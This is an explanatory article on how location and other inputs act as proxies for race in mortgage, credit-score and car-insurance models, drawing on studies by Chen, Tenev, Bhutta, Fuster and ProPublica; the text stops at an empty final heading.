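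In the 2020 census, the typical Black resident of a US metropolitan area lived in a tract that was 41 percent Black, and the typical white resident lived in one that was 9 percent Black. Suppose that Black borrowers defaulted more often than everyone else by the same margin in every tract, that nothing else affected default, and that borrowers lived in the same places as other residents. By the rule above, if a model used only the census tract, its average predictions for Black and white borrowers would differ by about 32 percent of that margin. The share would be larger in a more segregated area such as Detroit.

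Chen and colleagues proved an equivalent result while studying how far an auditor goes wrong when estimating a racial gap without knowing anyone's race. In one of their methods, the auditor counts each person partly towards each racial group, according to that group's probability where the person lives. This method misses the part of the gap that arises between people who live in the same place. The auditor's estimate equals the gap in a location-only model's average predictions, so both fall short by the same amount, which would be 3.2 of the 5 points in the example.

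The rule fails if place has its own effect on decisions, and leaving race out can then widen a gap instead of shrinking it. In another of Chen and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a lender approves the disadvantaged group 10 points more often than the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, but approves both groups 50 points more often in the high-income neighbourhood than in the low-income one. The neighbourhoods have the same 70–30 mixes as before. Overall, the lender approves 55 percent of the advantaged group and 45 percent of the disadvantaged group. A model trained on these decisions with neighbourhood as its only input would predict a gap of 18.4 points instead of the actual 10, because it would keep the effect of place but lose most of the preference for the disadvantaged group.

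### The regression version

Real models have many inputs, and some of them tell the model about both location and race. In a linear regression, the effect of leaving race out has an exact formula, which statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*:

location's coefficient = location's own effect + (the attribute's effect × the attribute's partial association with location)

A coefficient is how much the prediction changes when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. The partial association is location's coefficient in a second regression, which predicts the missing attribute, here race, from all of the model's inputs. It measures how much location adds to predicting race beyond what income, debts and the other inputs already provide.

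In the two-neighbourhood example, location is 0 for Northside and 1 for Southside. Location has no effect of its own, the attribute adds 5 points to the default rate, and the share of A rises by 0.6 from Northside to Southside. The formula gives 0 + 5 × 0.6 = 3 points, which is the difference between the predictions of 6 and 9 percent. If living in Southside also raised everyone's risk by 1 point, the coefficient would be 4. The trained model would not separate the 1 point due to the place from the 3 points due to who lives there.

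How much of race's effect location picks up depends on the model's other inputs. If they already contain most of the information about race that location would provide, location adds little. But controlling for income may not be enough to remove location's link to race, because Black and white households with the same income tend to live in different neighbourhoods.

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) gave ZIP codes and credit scores as examples of inputs that people dispute because they correlate with race, gender or age. A model that is not given those attributes can put too much weight on such inputs. Pope and Sydnor distinguished this extra weight from an input's legitimate predictive value and proposed a way to remove it, which they tested on data from a US programme for profiling unemployed workers.

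Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, works through a small example with education instead of location. In an imaginary society, everyone earns a base salary of 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, but employers pay immigrants 500 less. An analyst fits a regression to ten people's salaries without their ethnicity and gets

salary = 602 + 128 × years of education

The extra 28 per year comes entirely from leaving out ethnicity. Immigrants in the data have less education on average, so low education partly stands in for being an immigrant in the regression and lowers the predicted salary. Collecting more data would not remove this bias, which disappears only if ethnicity has no effect on salary or no correlation with education.

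Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether that is right depends on what the model is compared with. In the example, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and differences in education would justify only 260 of that. Under the ethnicity-blind model, the gap is about 333, which is more than education justifies but much less than the gap in the original salaries. About 73 of the unjustified 500, or 15 percent, remains.

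That percentage follows from the same rule as the 36 percent in the neighbourhood example. When a linear regression omits an attribute that has a constant effect, the share that carries over is the fraction of the attribute's variance that the model's inputs explain, which is the R² from predicting the attribute with those inputs. When place is the only input, this R² is the segregation ratio.

*Fair quantile regression* (2019) predicts birth weight with and without information on whether the mother is Black. In these data, Black mothers are much less likely to be married, and leaving race out raised the coefficient for being married. Marital status and the other inputs only partly replaced race, so the race-blind model overestimated the weights of babies born to Black mothers, especially at the low end of the weight range. This is the same kind of error as predicting 6 percent for a member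 of A in Northside.

### Combinations of harmless-looking inputs

Deleting race from a dataset leaves information about race in the other columns. Computer scientists and lawyers call this *redundant encoding*, and *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) helped bring the problem into the legal debate. A single input, such as census tract in a highly segregated city, can be enough to predict a person's race, and so can a combination of inputs that are each only weakly related to race.

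Suppose two groups are the same size, and a lender has a list of yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Each fact is true for 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. Guessing an applicant's group from a single fact would be right 60 percent of the time. Choosing the group that most of the facts point to would be right about 85 percent of the time with 25 facts, and about 98 percent with 101. These figures hold only if the facts are independent within each group, so that each one adds new information.

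Inputs that reveal nothing separately can also reveal a lot together. In a hypothetical square city, one group lives in the north-east and south-west quarters, and another group of equal size lives in the other two. Each group makes up half the people in the north and half the people in the east, so neither latitude nor longitude alone helps predict a resident's group, but the two together identify it perfectly. A linear regression that adds separate effects of latitude and longitude would miss this pattern, but a decision tree can find it because it divides people by one input and then divides each part again by another.

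Race is never an input to this process. The model combines latitude and longitude only if the combination helps to predict the outcome. If both groups in the square city repaid their loans equally often, and the quarters did not differ in any other relevant way, the pattern would not help the model predict repayment.

If the groups did differ, removing an obvious proxy might lead the model to use other inputs instead. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that when the most intuitive proxies are removed, a model will use less intuitive ones. Removing every input that correlates with race is not realistic. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* quotes Ellen Kurtz, who directed research at Philadelphia's adult probation department, as saying, "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything." The article also reports that in New York City's data on defendants awaiting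 trial, all the commonly used inputs were correlated with race, including the current charge.

### How well models recover race in practice

*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) found that even with many inputs, a model could not identify people's race almost perfectly, as textbook accounts suggest it could with enough of them. The study used the American medical records of about 5.2 million patients who had reported their race or ethnicity. It trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict race or ethnicity from first names, surnames and the racial make-up of patients' census areas. It then added more than 1,000 other inputs, including age, marital status, insurance, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures.

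The additions helped very little. With names and places alone, the model identified 40 percent of Black patients, and 74 percent of the people it labelled Black were Black. With everything included, these figures rose to 44 percent and 79 percent. Medical inputs overlap with one another and with what a name and address already reveal, so they add less than in the textbook argument, where each new input is an independent clue.

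The gains were larger for some of the smallest groups. Adding administrative data, such as insurance plans and visit counts, helped the model identify about 45 percent more American Indian and Alaska Native patients. An average over all patients would barely show this increase.

This is good evidence that more data doesn't automatically reveal everyone's race, but much weaker evidence that redundant encoding is harmless. The comparison began with names and addresses, which are among the best clues to race, so the other inputs had less to add. When Cheng and colleagues removed names and addresses, the remaining inputs together approached the accuracy of names and addresses but never matched it. So a model without an address can still have a good deal of information about race.

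Some data sources can reveal race on their own. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which models identified patients' race from X-ray images with AUC scores between 0.91 and 0.99. In another study, models distinguished Black from white patients using clinical notes, with scores as high as 0.83, although more than 40 physicians could not do so from the same notes. Cheng and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Talia Gillis's analysis of Boston mortgage data, which found that standard loan-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did. Location is therefore not always the strongest proxy for race in a lender's data, even though it attracts the most suspicion.

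A model can also reproduce a gap between groups without reliably identifying each person's race, because small shifts in probability, repeated across millions of people, are enough to produce one. Under the assumptions of the variance rule, the predictions of a model using only census tracts would reproduce about a third of a Black–white gap, even though a tract alone is often not enough to tell whether a resident is Black.

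### Planting bias in real mortgage decisions

It is hard to measure how much bias a model has copied from historical lending data, because nobody knows what lenders would have decided without that bias. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) avoids this problem by adding a known amount of bias to real decisions. Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, used 2,067,993 home-purchase loan applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 9.5 percent of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 6.2 percent of everyone else. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials until the group's denial rate had roughly doubled.

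Tenev then trained XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. The model received the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, several facts about the property, and the state and county. It did not receive the applicant's ethnicity. Tenev set the cutoff so that the model would deny about as many applicants overall as were denied in the altered data.

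| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with planted bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| XGBoost without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |

The model reproduced most of the increase. It couldn't have learned which Hispanic applicants had lost their approvals, because Tenev picked them at random. It could only learn that applicants with certain combinations of inputs were denied more often than their finances would explain, and Hispanic applicants had those combinations more often. The cutoff probably made the effect look larger, just as the 7.5 percent cutoff turned a small gap in predictions into a large gap in refusals. So the 17.3 percent doesn't mean that the inputs revealed ethnicity almost perfectly.

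The experiment also doesn't show how much of this was due to location. The inputs included state and county, but Tenev did not report a version without geography. Tenev suggests that a model may use location or property type to match biased decisions. Income, credit score and the type of home could also have helped the model reproduce some of the bias. Tenev adds that whether a model copies bias depends on the data and the model, since some groups may not differ enough in their other characteristics for even a flexible model to tell them apart.

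In a second run, Tenev tied the bias to place by changing approvals to denials in the census tracts with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. The number of planted denials matched the first run. This resembles redlining. The new model again received no ethnicity, and it received the county, which is much larger than a tract, but not the tract itself. It still reproduced the neighbourhood-level bias, denying many of the applicants whose approvals Tenev had reversed.

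Giving the model everyone's ethnicity would make location redundant in Northside and Southside, but not in this second case. A non-Hispanic applicant in one of the targeted tracts faced the same planted denial as a Hispanic neighbour, so the address would still help predict the decision.

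## How much of the racial gap in lending runs through location?

In US mortgage lending, most of the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants does not seem to come from models that use addresses. Fair-lending rules bar the automated systems that assess most applications from using race, neighbourhood or ZIP code. Yet a lender that followed these systems' recommendations would reject Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants, which is roughly the gap in lenders' actual decisions. Location can also affect lending through house prices, local competition and where lenders advertise, but researchers know much less about the size of those effects.

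A study isolates the effect of location if it changes only the information about place. For example, a researcher could train one model with ZIP codes and another without them, or submit the same application from two addresses. Most lending studies instead compare racial groups and report either a raw gap or a conditional gap, the gap that remains after accounting for legitimate factors such as credit history. A conditional gap could be due to location, a loan officer's prejudice, or financial facts that the researcher couldn't see.

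### Where location enters a lending decision

The main US credit scores are built from people's borrowing records. VantageScore, which runs from 300 to 850, estimates how likely someone is to fall at least 90 days behind on a bill within the next two years. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the published weights for one version, and none of the weighted factors is a location feature. Payment history counts for 40 percent, the age and type of credit for 21 percent, the share of credit limits in use for 20 percent and balances for 11 percent. Recent borrowing and available credit make up the rest.

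Mortgage lenders usually also run an application through an automated underwriting system, a program that recommends whether to approve it. The three main systems belong to the Federal Housing Administration and to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control that buy mortgages from lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) lists the inputs to Fannie Mae's system, which include the borrower's credit history, savings, and debts relative to income, the loan size relative to the home's value, and the property type. Fannie Mae does not publish the formula, but a federal regulator reviews it every quarter for compliance with fair-lending law.

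Some lenders have used addresses directly. The oil company Amoco once scored credit applications with a model that gave low ratings to certain ZIP codes in Atlanta. In a 1980 case that Sandy and colleagues cite, a plaintiff showed the court a chart comparing acceptance rates in those ZIP codes with their non-white share of residents. The court ruled that this was not enough to establish even an initial case of discrimination. Lenders in some other countries have also scored addresses. A Finnish tribunal has ruled on the practice, and German law restricts it.

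A lender that doesn't use addresses as an input can still be influenced by location, most obviously through the value of the house. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 for a home and asks to borrow $180,000, or 90 percent of its value. If an appraiser values the house at only $180,000 because of its neighbourhood, the loan becomes 100 percent of the value, and the lender may refuse it even though its underwriting system receives only the percentage.

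An applicant's education can also indicate location, since many people study close to home. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes a dispute over the lender Upstart, whose model used educational data. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart in a letter that its model would not trigger enforcement action. Several senators objected that using this data could lead to discrimination against minorities, and advocacy groups complained that the Bureau had not tried to replicate the company's fair-lending analysis. Such concerns have kept some unconventional data out of lending altogether. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting* (Lam, 2024) proposes a way to adjust such data so that lenders could use it without redlining.

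Location also matters before anyone applies. A bank that advertises only in white suburbs could treat every application identically and still lend mostly to white borrowers. Data on denials would not show this, because people who never hear from the bank don't appear in it. Bhutta and colleagues looked for discouragement at a slightly later stage by comparing the number of formal applications with the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders. After a credit check, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to have an application, and Hispanic borrowers were somewhat less likely. This is some evidence against widespread discouragement of Black borrowers once a lender has checked their credit, but the comparison doesn't measure where lenders look for customers.

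### Mortgage decisions without an address

Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. They used the confidential version of the data that lenders must report to the government, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of the automated systems. Lenders rejected about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the white rate. The gap shrank as the researchers accounted for more information:

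| What the comparison accounts for | Extra denials of Black applicants, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, income, loan size relative to home value, county, lender and other factors | 2 |

The automated recommendations alone would have produced a gap of about 9 points. The gap in lenders' decisions was larger because lenders often impose stricter standards of their own. On average, Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower than white applicants, and they also had lower incomes, higher debts relative to income and smaller down payments. The systems would therefore have recommended a smaller share of them for approval even without any information that could identify their race.

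This comparison does not isolate the effect of location, but the gap in the automated recommendations cannot come from the models using addresses, because the models don't receive them. Location could still contribute to the gap through the value of the house, or through its earlier effects on people's jobs, wealth and credit records. The model would then be responding to people's actual finances, however unfairly they came about, rather than using location as a proxy for race.

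Differences between counties cannot explain the remaining 2 points, because the researchers compared applicants in the same county and month, but differences between neighbourhoods within a county could. The researchers controlled for county at the same time as credit scores, debts and other factors, so the drop from 4.3 to 2 points doesn't show how much of the gap was due to county.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that missing financial information accounts for at least some of the 2 points. Among applicants who looked the same in the data, the automated systems recommended approval 1.5 points less often for Black applicants. Since the systems cannot use race, they must have been responding to something the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) also warns that some lenders consider cash reserves, and that wealth differs greatly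 by race even among people with the same income.

The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps between Black and white applicants, with a correlation of 0.63, and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. This pattern would arise if strict lenders applied the same tough standards to everyone and Black applicants failed them more often. The pattern doesn't show that the standards were justified, although stricter lenders' loans did perform better.

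The unexplained gap was somewhat larger in media markets where people searched Google more often for racially charged terms, a measure of racial prejudice. But the unexplained gap in the automated recommendations was also larger there, and a loan officer's prejudice could not have caused that.

In 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported, using public data on 2019 mortgage applications, that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Banking trade groups objected that the analysis omitted credit scores, which the public data do not contain, and excluded government-backed loans.

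The missing credit scores probably made a large difference. With a white denial rate of 8 percent, an 80 percent increase would be about 6 percentage points, while the 2-point gap that Bhutta and colleagues found would be a 25 percent increase. They also note that other studies without credit scores estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, which accounts for credit scores, found a gap of 2.9 points. The samples differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The Markup and its critics were arguing about the size of the racial gap, and neither tested how much of it was due to location.

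### Credit scores and ZIP codes in North Carolina

If credit scores explain much of the gap in mortgage decisions, it matters whether the scores are unfair to some places. Sandy and colleagues examined the VantageScores of 497,949 consumers in North Carolina in March 2010. They did not know anyone's race, so they used the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code, which they measured separately from census data and from mortgage applications.

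Scores differed a lot between ZIP codes. The tenth of consumers living where the proportion of white mortgage applicants was lowest, at 43 percent on average, had a mean score of 648. The tenth living where it was highest, at 97 percent, had a mean score of 708. The first group had also applied for credit more often in the past year, and 7 percent of its accounts had been past due, compared with 3 percent in the second group.

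The company does not publish its formula, so the researchers approximated it with a linear regression on 13 measures from people's credit files. The regression explained about 75 percent of the variation in scores. They then added the racial make-up of each ZIP code to see whether it predicted any of the remaining variation. Each additional percentage point in the Black share of residents was associated with a score 0.22 points lower. For two people with the same measured credit history, the predicted score would therefore be 9.2 points lower in a ZIP code that was 45.2 percent Black than in one that was 3.5 percent Black.

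The difference was 8.7 points when the researchers used the racial make-up of mortgage applicants instead of residents. Among consumers who already had a mortgage, it was between 4.3 and 4.7 points. These differences are small on a scale from 300 to 850, but they could matter to someone near a cutoff, such as the minimum score of 620 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac typically require.

Credit history accounts for most of the raw difference. Residents were 53 percent Black on average in the group of ZIP codes with a mean score of 648, and 3 percent Black in the group with a mean of 708. At 0.22 points per percentage point, that difference of 50 percentage points would correspond to about 11 of the 60 points between the two mean scores.

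ZIP code is not among VantageScore's published inputs, so someone who moved and kept the same credit file would keep the same score. The 9.2 points therefore do not measure the effect of living in a Black neighbourhood, although Sandy and colleagues describe them as the decline a consumer would experience after moving from one ZIP code to the other. If the researchers had known the exact formula and inputs, they could have predicted every score perfectly, and the racial make-up of the ZIP code would have added nothing to the prediction.

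The 9.2 points must therefore reflect credit information that the regression left out or modeled too simply. For example, two people may have the same number of past-due accounts, but one may have missed payments last month and the other five years ago. If VantageScore distinguishes between them and the regression does not, part of the difference in their scores may appear as an effect of ZIP code.

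The researchers also tested whether the credit measures themselves were acting as proxies for race. Suppose a score puts extra weight on recent credit applications because they are more common among Black borrowers, who also default more often for other reasons. In an area where nearly everyone is white, that extra weight would not help predict default. A model developed there should leave it out and give people in Black areas higher scores.

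Sandy and colleagues therefore refitted their regression using only the 15,360 sampled consumers in the 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1 percent of mortgage applicants were white. They used it to predict scores in the ZIP codes with the highest proportions of Black applicants. The average prediction was 658.7, almost the same as the 658.9 from the statewide regression. They concluded that the credit measures were unlikely to be proxies for race.

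The test can't support that conclusion, because both regressions predict the VantageScore rather than whether people repaid their debts. VantageScore applies the same formula everywhere. Suppose it subtracts 5 points for each recent credit application, 2 of them only because applications correlate with race. It would subtract 5 points in an all-white ZIP code too, and a regression fitted there would recover the same 5 points. A useful version of the test would fit the two models to repayment records.

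The Federal Reserve Board had better information on race for a study it completed in 2007, because it combined Social Security Administration race data with a nationally representative sample of credit records. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Board concluded that credit scores affect groups differently but credit characteristics do not act as proxies for race. Kumar and colleagues consider the Board's definition of a proxy too limited.

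An analyst who knows only the racial make-up of a ZIP code also can't easily tell whose scores are low. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The true racial gap in approvals is 40 percentage points, but an analyst who assumed that everyone belonged to their neighbourhood's majority race would report 100. Sandy and colleagues avoided this mistake by using racial proportions, but they still could not tell whether the low scores in a mostly Black ZIP code belonged to its Black or its white residents.

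### Dropping race and its closest correlates

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tested how much a racial gap shrinks when race and the inputs most closely related to it are removed from a mortgage model. They started with real applications from the Boston area in 1990. The records showed which loans lenders had approved but not which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess simulated defaults. They trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants, with about 50 variables each, then used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 new applicants.

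When the model received race, the distributions of predicted risk clearly differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Removing race changed the distributions little. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

Gillis and Spiess designed the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. Two applicants of different races with the same other characteristics had the same risk, so inferring race would not improve the predictions of a model that had all of those characteristics. Differences in finances alone could make the groups' predicted risks differ. The experiment is good evidence that deleting obvious proxies may leave a large gap, but not that the model infers race from the remaining inputs.

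The result also doesn't show how much any of the neighbourhood variables contributed, because the researchers removed all ten variables together. Gillis separately found that standard loan-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did in Boston mortgage data, which suggests that removing ZIP codes alone would leave most of the information about race in place.

Gillis and Spiess also point out that adding race to a model can sometimes narrow the gap. Suppose minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, and credit agencies treat those loans less favourably than bank loans. These borrowers' credit scores would then understate how reliably they repay. A model given their race could learn to put less weight on the score. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) study the related problem of how noisy credit data affects lending disparities. Errors in credit data could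 create a gap between two applicants living on the same street.

### When lenders adopt more flexible models

Lenders increasingly use machine learning in place of simpler statistical models, a change that could help or harm minority borrowers even if the inputs stay the same. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Predictably Unequal?*, using 9.37 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years, and 0.74 percent did.

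The researchers compared two versions of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with a random forest of 500 decision trees. The simpler regression treated income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value as having steady effects. The other regression divided each of these variables into ranges and estimated a separate effect for each range. The random forest could also learn how the variables interact, such as a low income mattering more for someone with a poor credit score.

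The table gives AUC scores, which are 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The last column shows how well each method identified Black and Hispanic borrowers from the same inputs.

| Method | Predicting default without race | Predicting default with race | Predicting whether a borrower is Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic regression | 0.8522 | 0.8526 | 0.7478 |
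| Logistic regression with ranges | 0.8569 | 0.8573 | 0.7485 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 | 0.7527 |

The random forest was the most accurate model. Compared with the logistic regression that used ranges, it lowered the predicted risk of most white and Asian borrowers. Among Black and Hispanic borrowers, about as many had their predicted risk raised as lowered. The share whose predicted risk fell was roughly 10 percentage points higher among white and Asian borrowers.

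Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations. One is *flexibility*: the random forest better captures how income, credit scores and other permitted inputs relate to default. For example, if risk rises steeply at low credit scores, a flexible model will predict higher risk for people with those scores, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. The other is *triangulation*, in which the model combines permitted inputs to recover information about race, and only this is proxy use in the strict sense.

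To compare triangulation with flexibility, the researchers measured how much accuracy improved when they replaced the logistic regression that used ranges with a random forest that also received race. Adding race to the logistic regression achieved between 2 and 8 percent of that improvement, depending on the measure of accuracy. They concluded that triangulation alone could account for at most 8 percent, so most of the improvement came from flexibility.

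That 8 percent is a share of the improvement in accuracy, not of the racial gap. Black borrowers had only about 2.5 percent of the loans, so a change that matters a great deal to them can have little effect on overall accuracy. Adding race to the logistic regression substantially raised their average predicted default rate, from 1.6 to 1.9 percent, but hardly changed the AUC.

The study doesn't isolate location either. The researchers used property ZIP codes to match records from two databases, but they gave every model the state as its only location feature. The comparison therefore shows the effect of changing the method while the location information stays the same.

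By a rough estimate from their figures, giving the race-blind logistic regression a more precise address, such as a census tract, might raise its average predicted default rate for Black borrowers by about 0.1 percentage points. That average was 0.3 points lower than when the model knew borrowers' race, and tracts capture about a third of a Black–white difference that is the same everywhere. The increase would be less than a tenth of the gap in actual default rates, which were 1.88 percent for Black borrowers and 0.71 percent for non-Hispanic white borrowers.

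This estimate covers only location's role as a proxy for race. It leaves out direct effects of place, such as falling house prices, which could be larger. It also assumes that mortgage borrowers are as segregated as other residents and that the model's other inputs reveal little about race. Even if the estimate is too low by half, lenders' financial inputs would still account for much more of the gap in predicted default than census tracts would.

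Predicted risk can affect approvals and interest rates in different ways. Fuster and colleagues also simulated a competitive market in which lenders offered each borrower the lowest interest rate that would cover the expected losses. With the random forest, lenders approved slightly more borrowers and the racial gap in approvals narrowed a little. But the gap in interest rates widened and rates became more spread out among Black and Hispanic borrowers, harms that approval figures alone would not show.

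### The price of a loan

To tell whether a lender is overcharging a borrower, a researcher has to separate the part of the interest rate that covers credit risk from the rest. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues did this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019) using loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies take on the risk of default and charge for it according to a schedule based on the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and a few other factors. If two borrowers have the same place on the schedule, a difference in their interest rates is hard to justify by credit risk.

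Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on loans to buy a home than otherwise equivalent borrowers, and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $200,000 loan is about $158 in the first year. The researchers estimated the total cost at $765 million a year. Lenders that relied on algorithms did not eliminate the gap, even though their customers often never met a loan officer.

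Bhutta and colleagues found smaller differences in loans from 2018 and 2019. Black borrowers paid an unexplained 1 basis point more in interest and Hispanic borrowers 2 more, or about $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Their upfront fees were also higher, by about $40 and $80 respectively. The studies used different data and controls, so the difference in their results doesn't show that discrimination fell.

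Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where lenders face less competition, or to borrowers who seem less likely to shop around. Either practice could make location important even if a lender had no interest in race. Suppose a lender charges everyone in one county an extra 10 basis points because it has few rivals there, and most of the county's borrowers are Black. Neighbours of different races would pay the same rate, but the lender's Black customers would pay more on average than its other customers, so location would cause part of the racial gap without acting as a proxy for race.

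The 7.9 basis points measure a difference between racial groups, not between places, so we cannot tell from them how often this happens. Bhutta and colleagues found that unexplained denials were no more common in counties where the four largest lenders had a bigger share of the market. But a lender with few rivals has more reason to raise its prices than to turn customers away. A better test would be to request quotes for the same borrower and loan in counties with different levels of competition.

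## Do insurance prices set by territory reflect risk, race or both?

Car insurance usually costs more in areas with large minority populations, mostly because insurers expect to pay more in claims there. In England and Wales, expected claims and a few other ordinary rating factors account for nearly all of the difference. In the United States, a 2017 investigation found gaps that average claims did not explain, and California's regulator traced some of them to how two insurers had grouped ZIP codes. Critics can consider even a price that matches expected claims unfair, because they object to charging people for risks that come with their neighbourhood.

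Most US car insurers openly use location to set prices, whereas the main mortgage underwriting systems exclude it. Location is directly related to the cost of insurance because traffic, theft and repair prices vary from place to place. So higher prices in a mostly Black ZIP code don't show whether an insurer is using location as a proxy for race.

### How an insurer prices a territory

An insurer first divides a state into rating territories, often by combining ZIP codes. It then estimates each territory's expected claim cost per car by multiplying the number of claims per car by the average cost of a claim. If a territory has 5 claims a year for every 100 cars and each claim costs $5,000 on average, the expected claim cost is $250 per car per year.

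The insurer then compares that figure with the state average. If the average is $200, the territory gets a factor of 1.25. The insurer multiplies a base rate by this factor and by others for the driver's age, record and car. With a base rate of $300 and a safe-driver factor of 0.8, a safe driver would pay $300 in this territory and $240 in an average one.

The insurer also needs to adjust for who lives in the territory. If many teenagers drive there, for example, part of the territory's high claim costs is due to their age. The insurer already charges teenagers more, so including their extra claims in the territory factor would charge for them twice.

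Small territories cause another problem, because one bad crash can distort their figures. If 200 cars normally cost $200 each in claims, a single extra claim of $40,000 doubles the average for that year. Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers, deal with this by blending a territory's own average with that of a larger area:

estimate = Z × the territory's average + (1 − Z) × the larger area's average

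Z is the territory's *credibility*, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of claims. If the average is $400 in the territory and $200 in the larger area, a Z of 0.25 gives an estimate of $250.

In California, an insurer needs claims from at least 6,000 accidents in a ZIP code before it can rely on its own data alone, according to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. With fewer, it must add the state's data, and if there still isn't enough, it may group the ZIP code with its neighbours. Some insurers choose the groups with K-means, an algorithm that sorts similar places into a set number of clusters.

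Grouping ZIP codes can create a racial gap in prices even if the insurer doesn't use race. Suppose claims in a rural, mostly white ZIP code cost $300 per car, and an insurer groups it with two rural neighbours of the same size where claims cost $150 per car. All three get a price based on the $200 average. A mostly Black city ZIP code where claims also cost $300 per car has enough claims to be priced separately, so its price is based on the full $300. The insurer has undercharged the mostly white ZIP code relative to the mostly Black one, although it has also overcharged the two rural neighbours.

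At least one insurer has used territory more deliberately, as a direct substitute for race. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reports that when insurers stopped asking applicants about race in the 1960s, MetLife began dividing cities into areas and applied stricter criteria for life insurance in the minority ones. In 2002, the company agreed to pay up to $160 million in compensation.

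### Prices and payouts in four US states

ProPublica, a news organisation, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* tested whether higher claims explained higher car insurance prices in minority ZIP codes. They asked every state for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. They divided each ZIP code's total liability payouts, which cover injuries and damage that drivers cause to others, by its number of insured cars.

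They compared these losses with quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives about 13,000 miles a year. For each insurer, they fitted one curve relating price to average losses in minority ZIP codes and another for the remaining ZIP codes. They then compared the two curves' average prices in high-loss ZIP codes, those with losses above $200 per car in Illinois and $250 elsewhere.

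| State | Definition of a minority ZIP code | Insurers charging at least 10% more there |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | More than 50% minority | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | More than 50% minority | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | More than 66% minority | 9 of 18 |
| California | More than 66% minority, with low incomes and many uninsured drivers | 8 of 21 |

The gap also appeared in wealthier areas. Safeco charged the imaginary driver 13 percent more in View Park, an affluent Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, than in a mostly white suburb with similar losses.

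In Illinois, the gap appeared at every level of losses, but much of it was between Chicago and the rest of the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, although prices for property damage can vary. For many insurers, the gap almost disappears when the comparison includes only Chicago:

| Insurer | Extra charge in minority ZIP codes, all of Illinois | Extra charge in minority ZIP codes, Chicago only |
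|---|---|---|
| State Farm Mutual | 19% | −0.5% |
| Liberty Mutual Fire | 23% | 0.3% |
| Allstate Fire and Casualty | 23% | 4% |
| Progressive Northern | 21% | 15% |
| Geico General | 21% | 19% |

A single price for Chicago could create part of the statewide gap. The price has to cover the city's average cost, so drivers in its low-loss ZIP codes would pay more than drivers in suburbs with equally low losses. The extra cost would fall heavily on minority drivers because Illinois's minority ZIP codes are concentrated in and around Chicago, but their white neighbours would pay it too.

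That can't explain the price gaps at Geico and Progressive within the city. Geico Casualty quoted $409 for the imaginary driver in a ZIP code in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority neighbourhood where insurers paid out $172 per car. It quoted $338 in mostly white Lake View, where insurers paid out $216.

After the investigation, an Illinois state senator proposed banning ZIP codes from insurance pricing. Saxena and colleagues report that the bill failed and that another legislator introduced a similar one in 2023.

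### What the industry disputed

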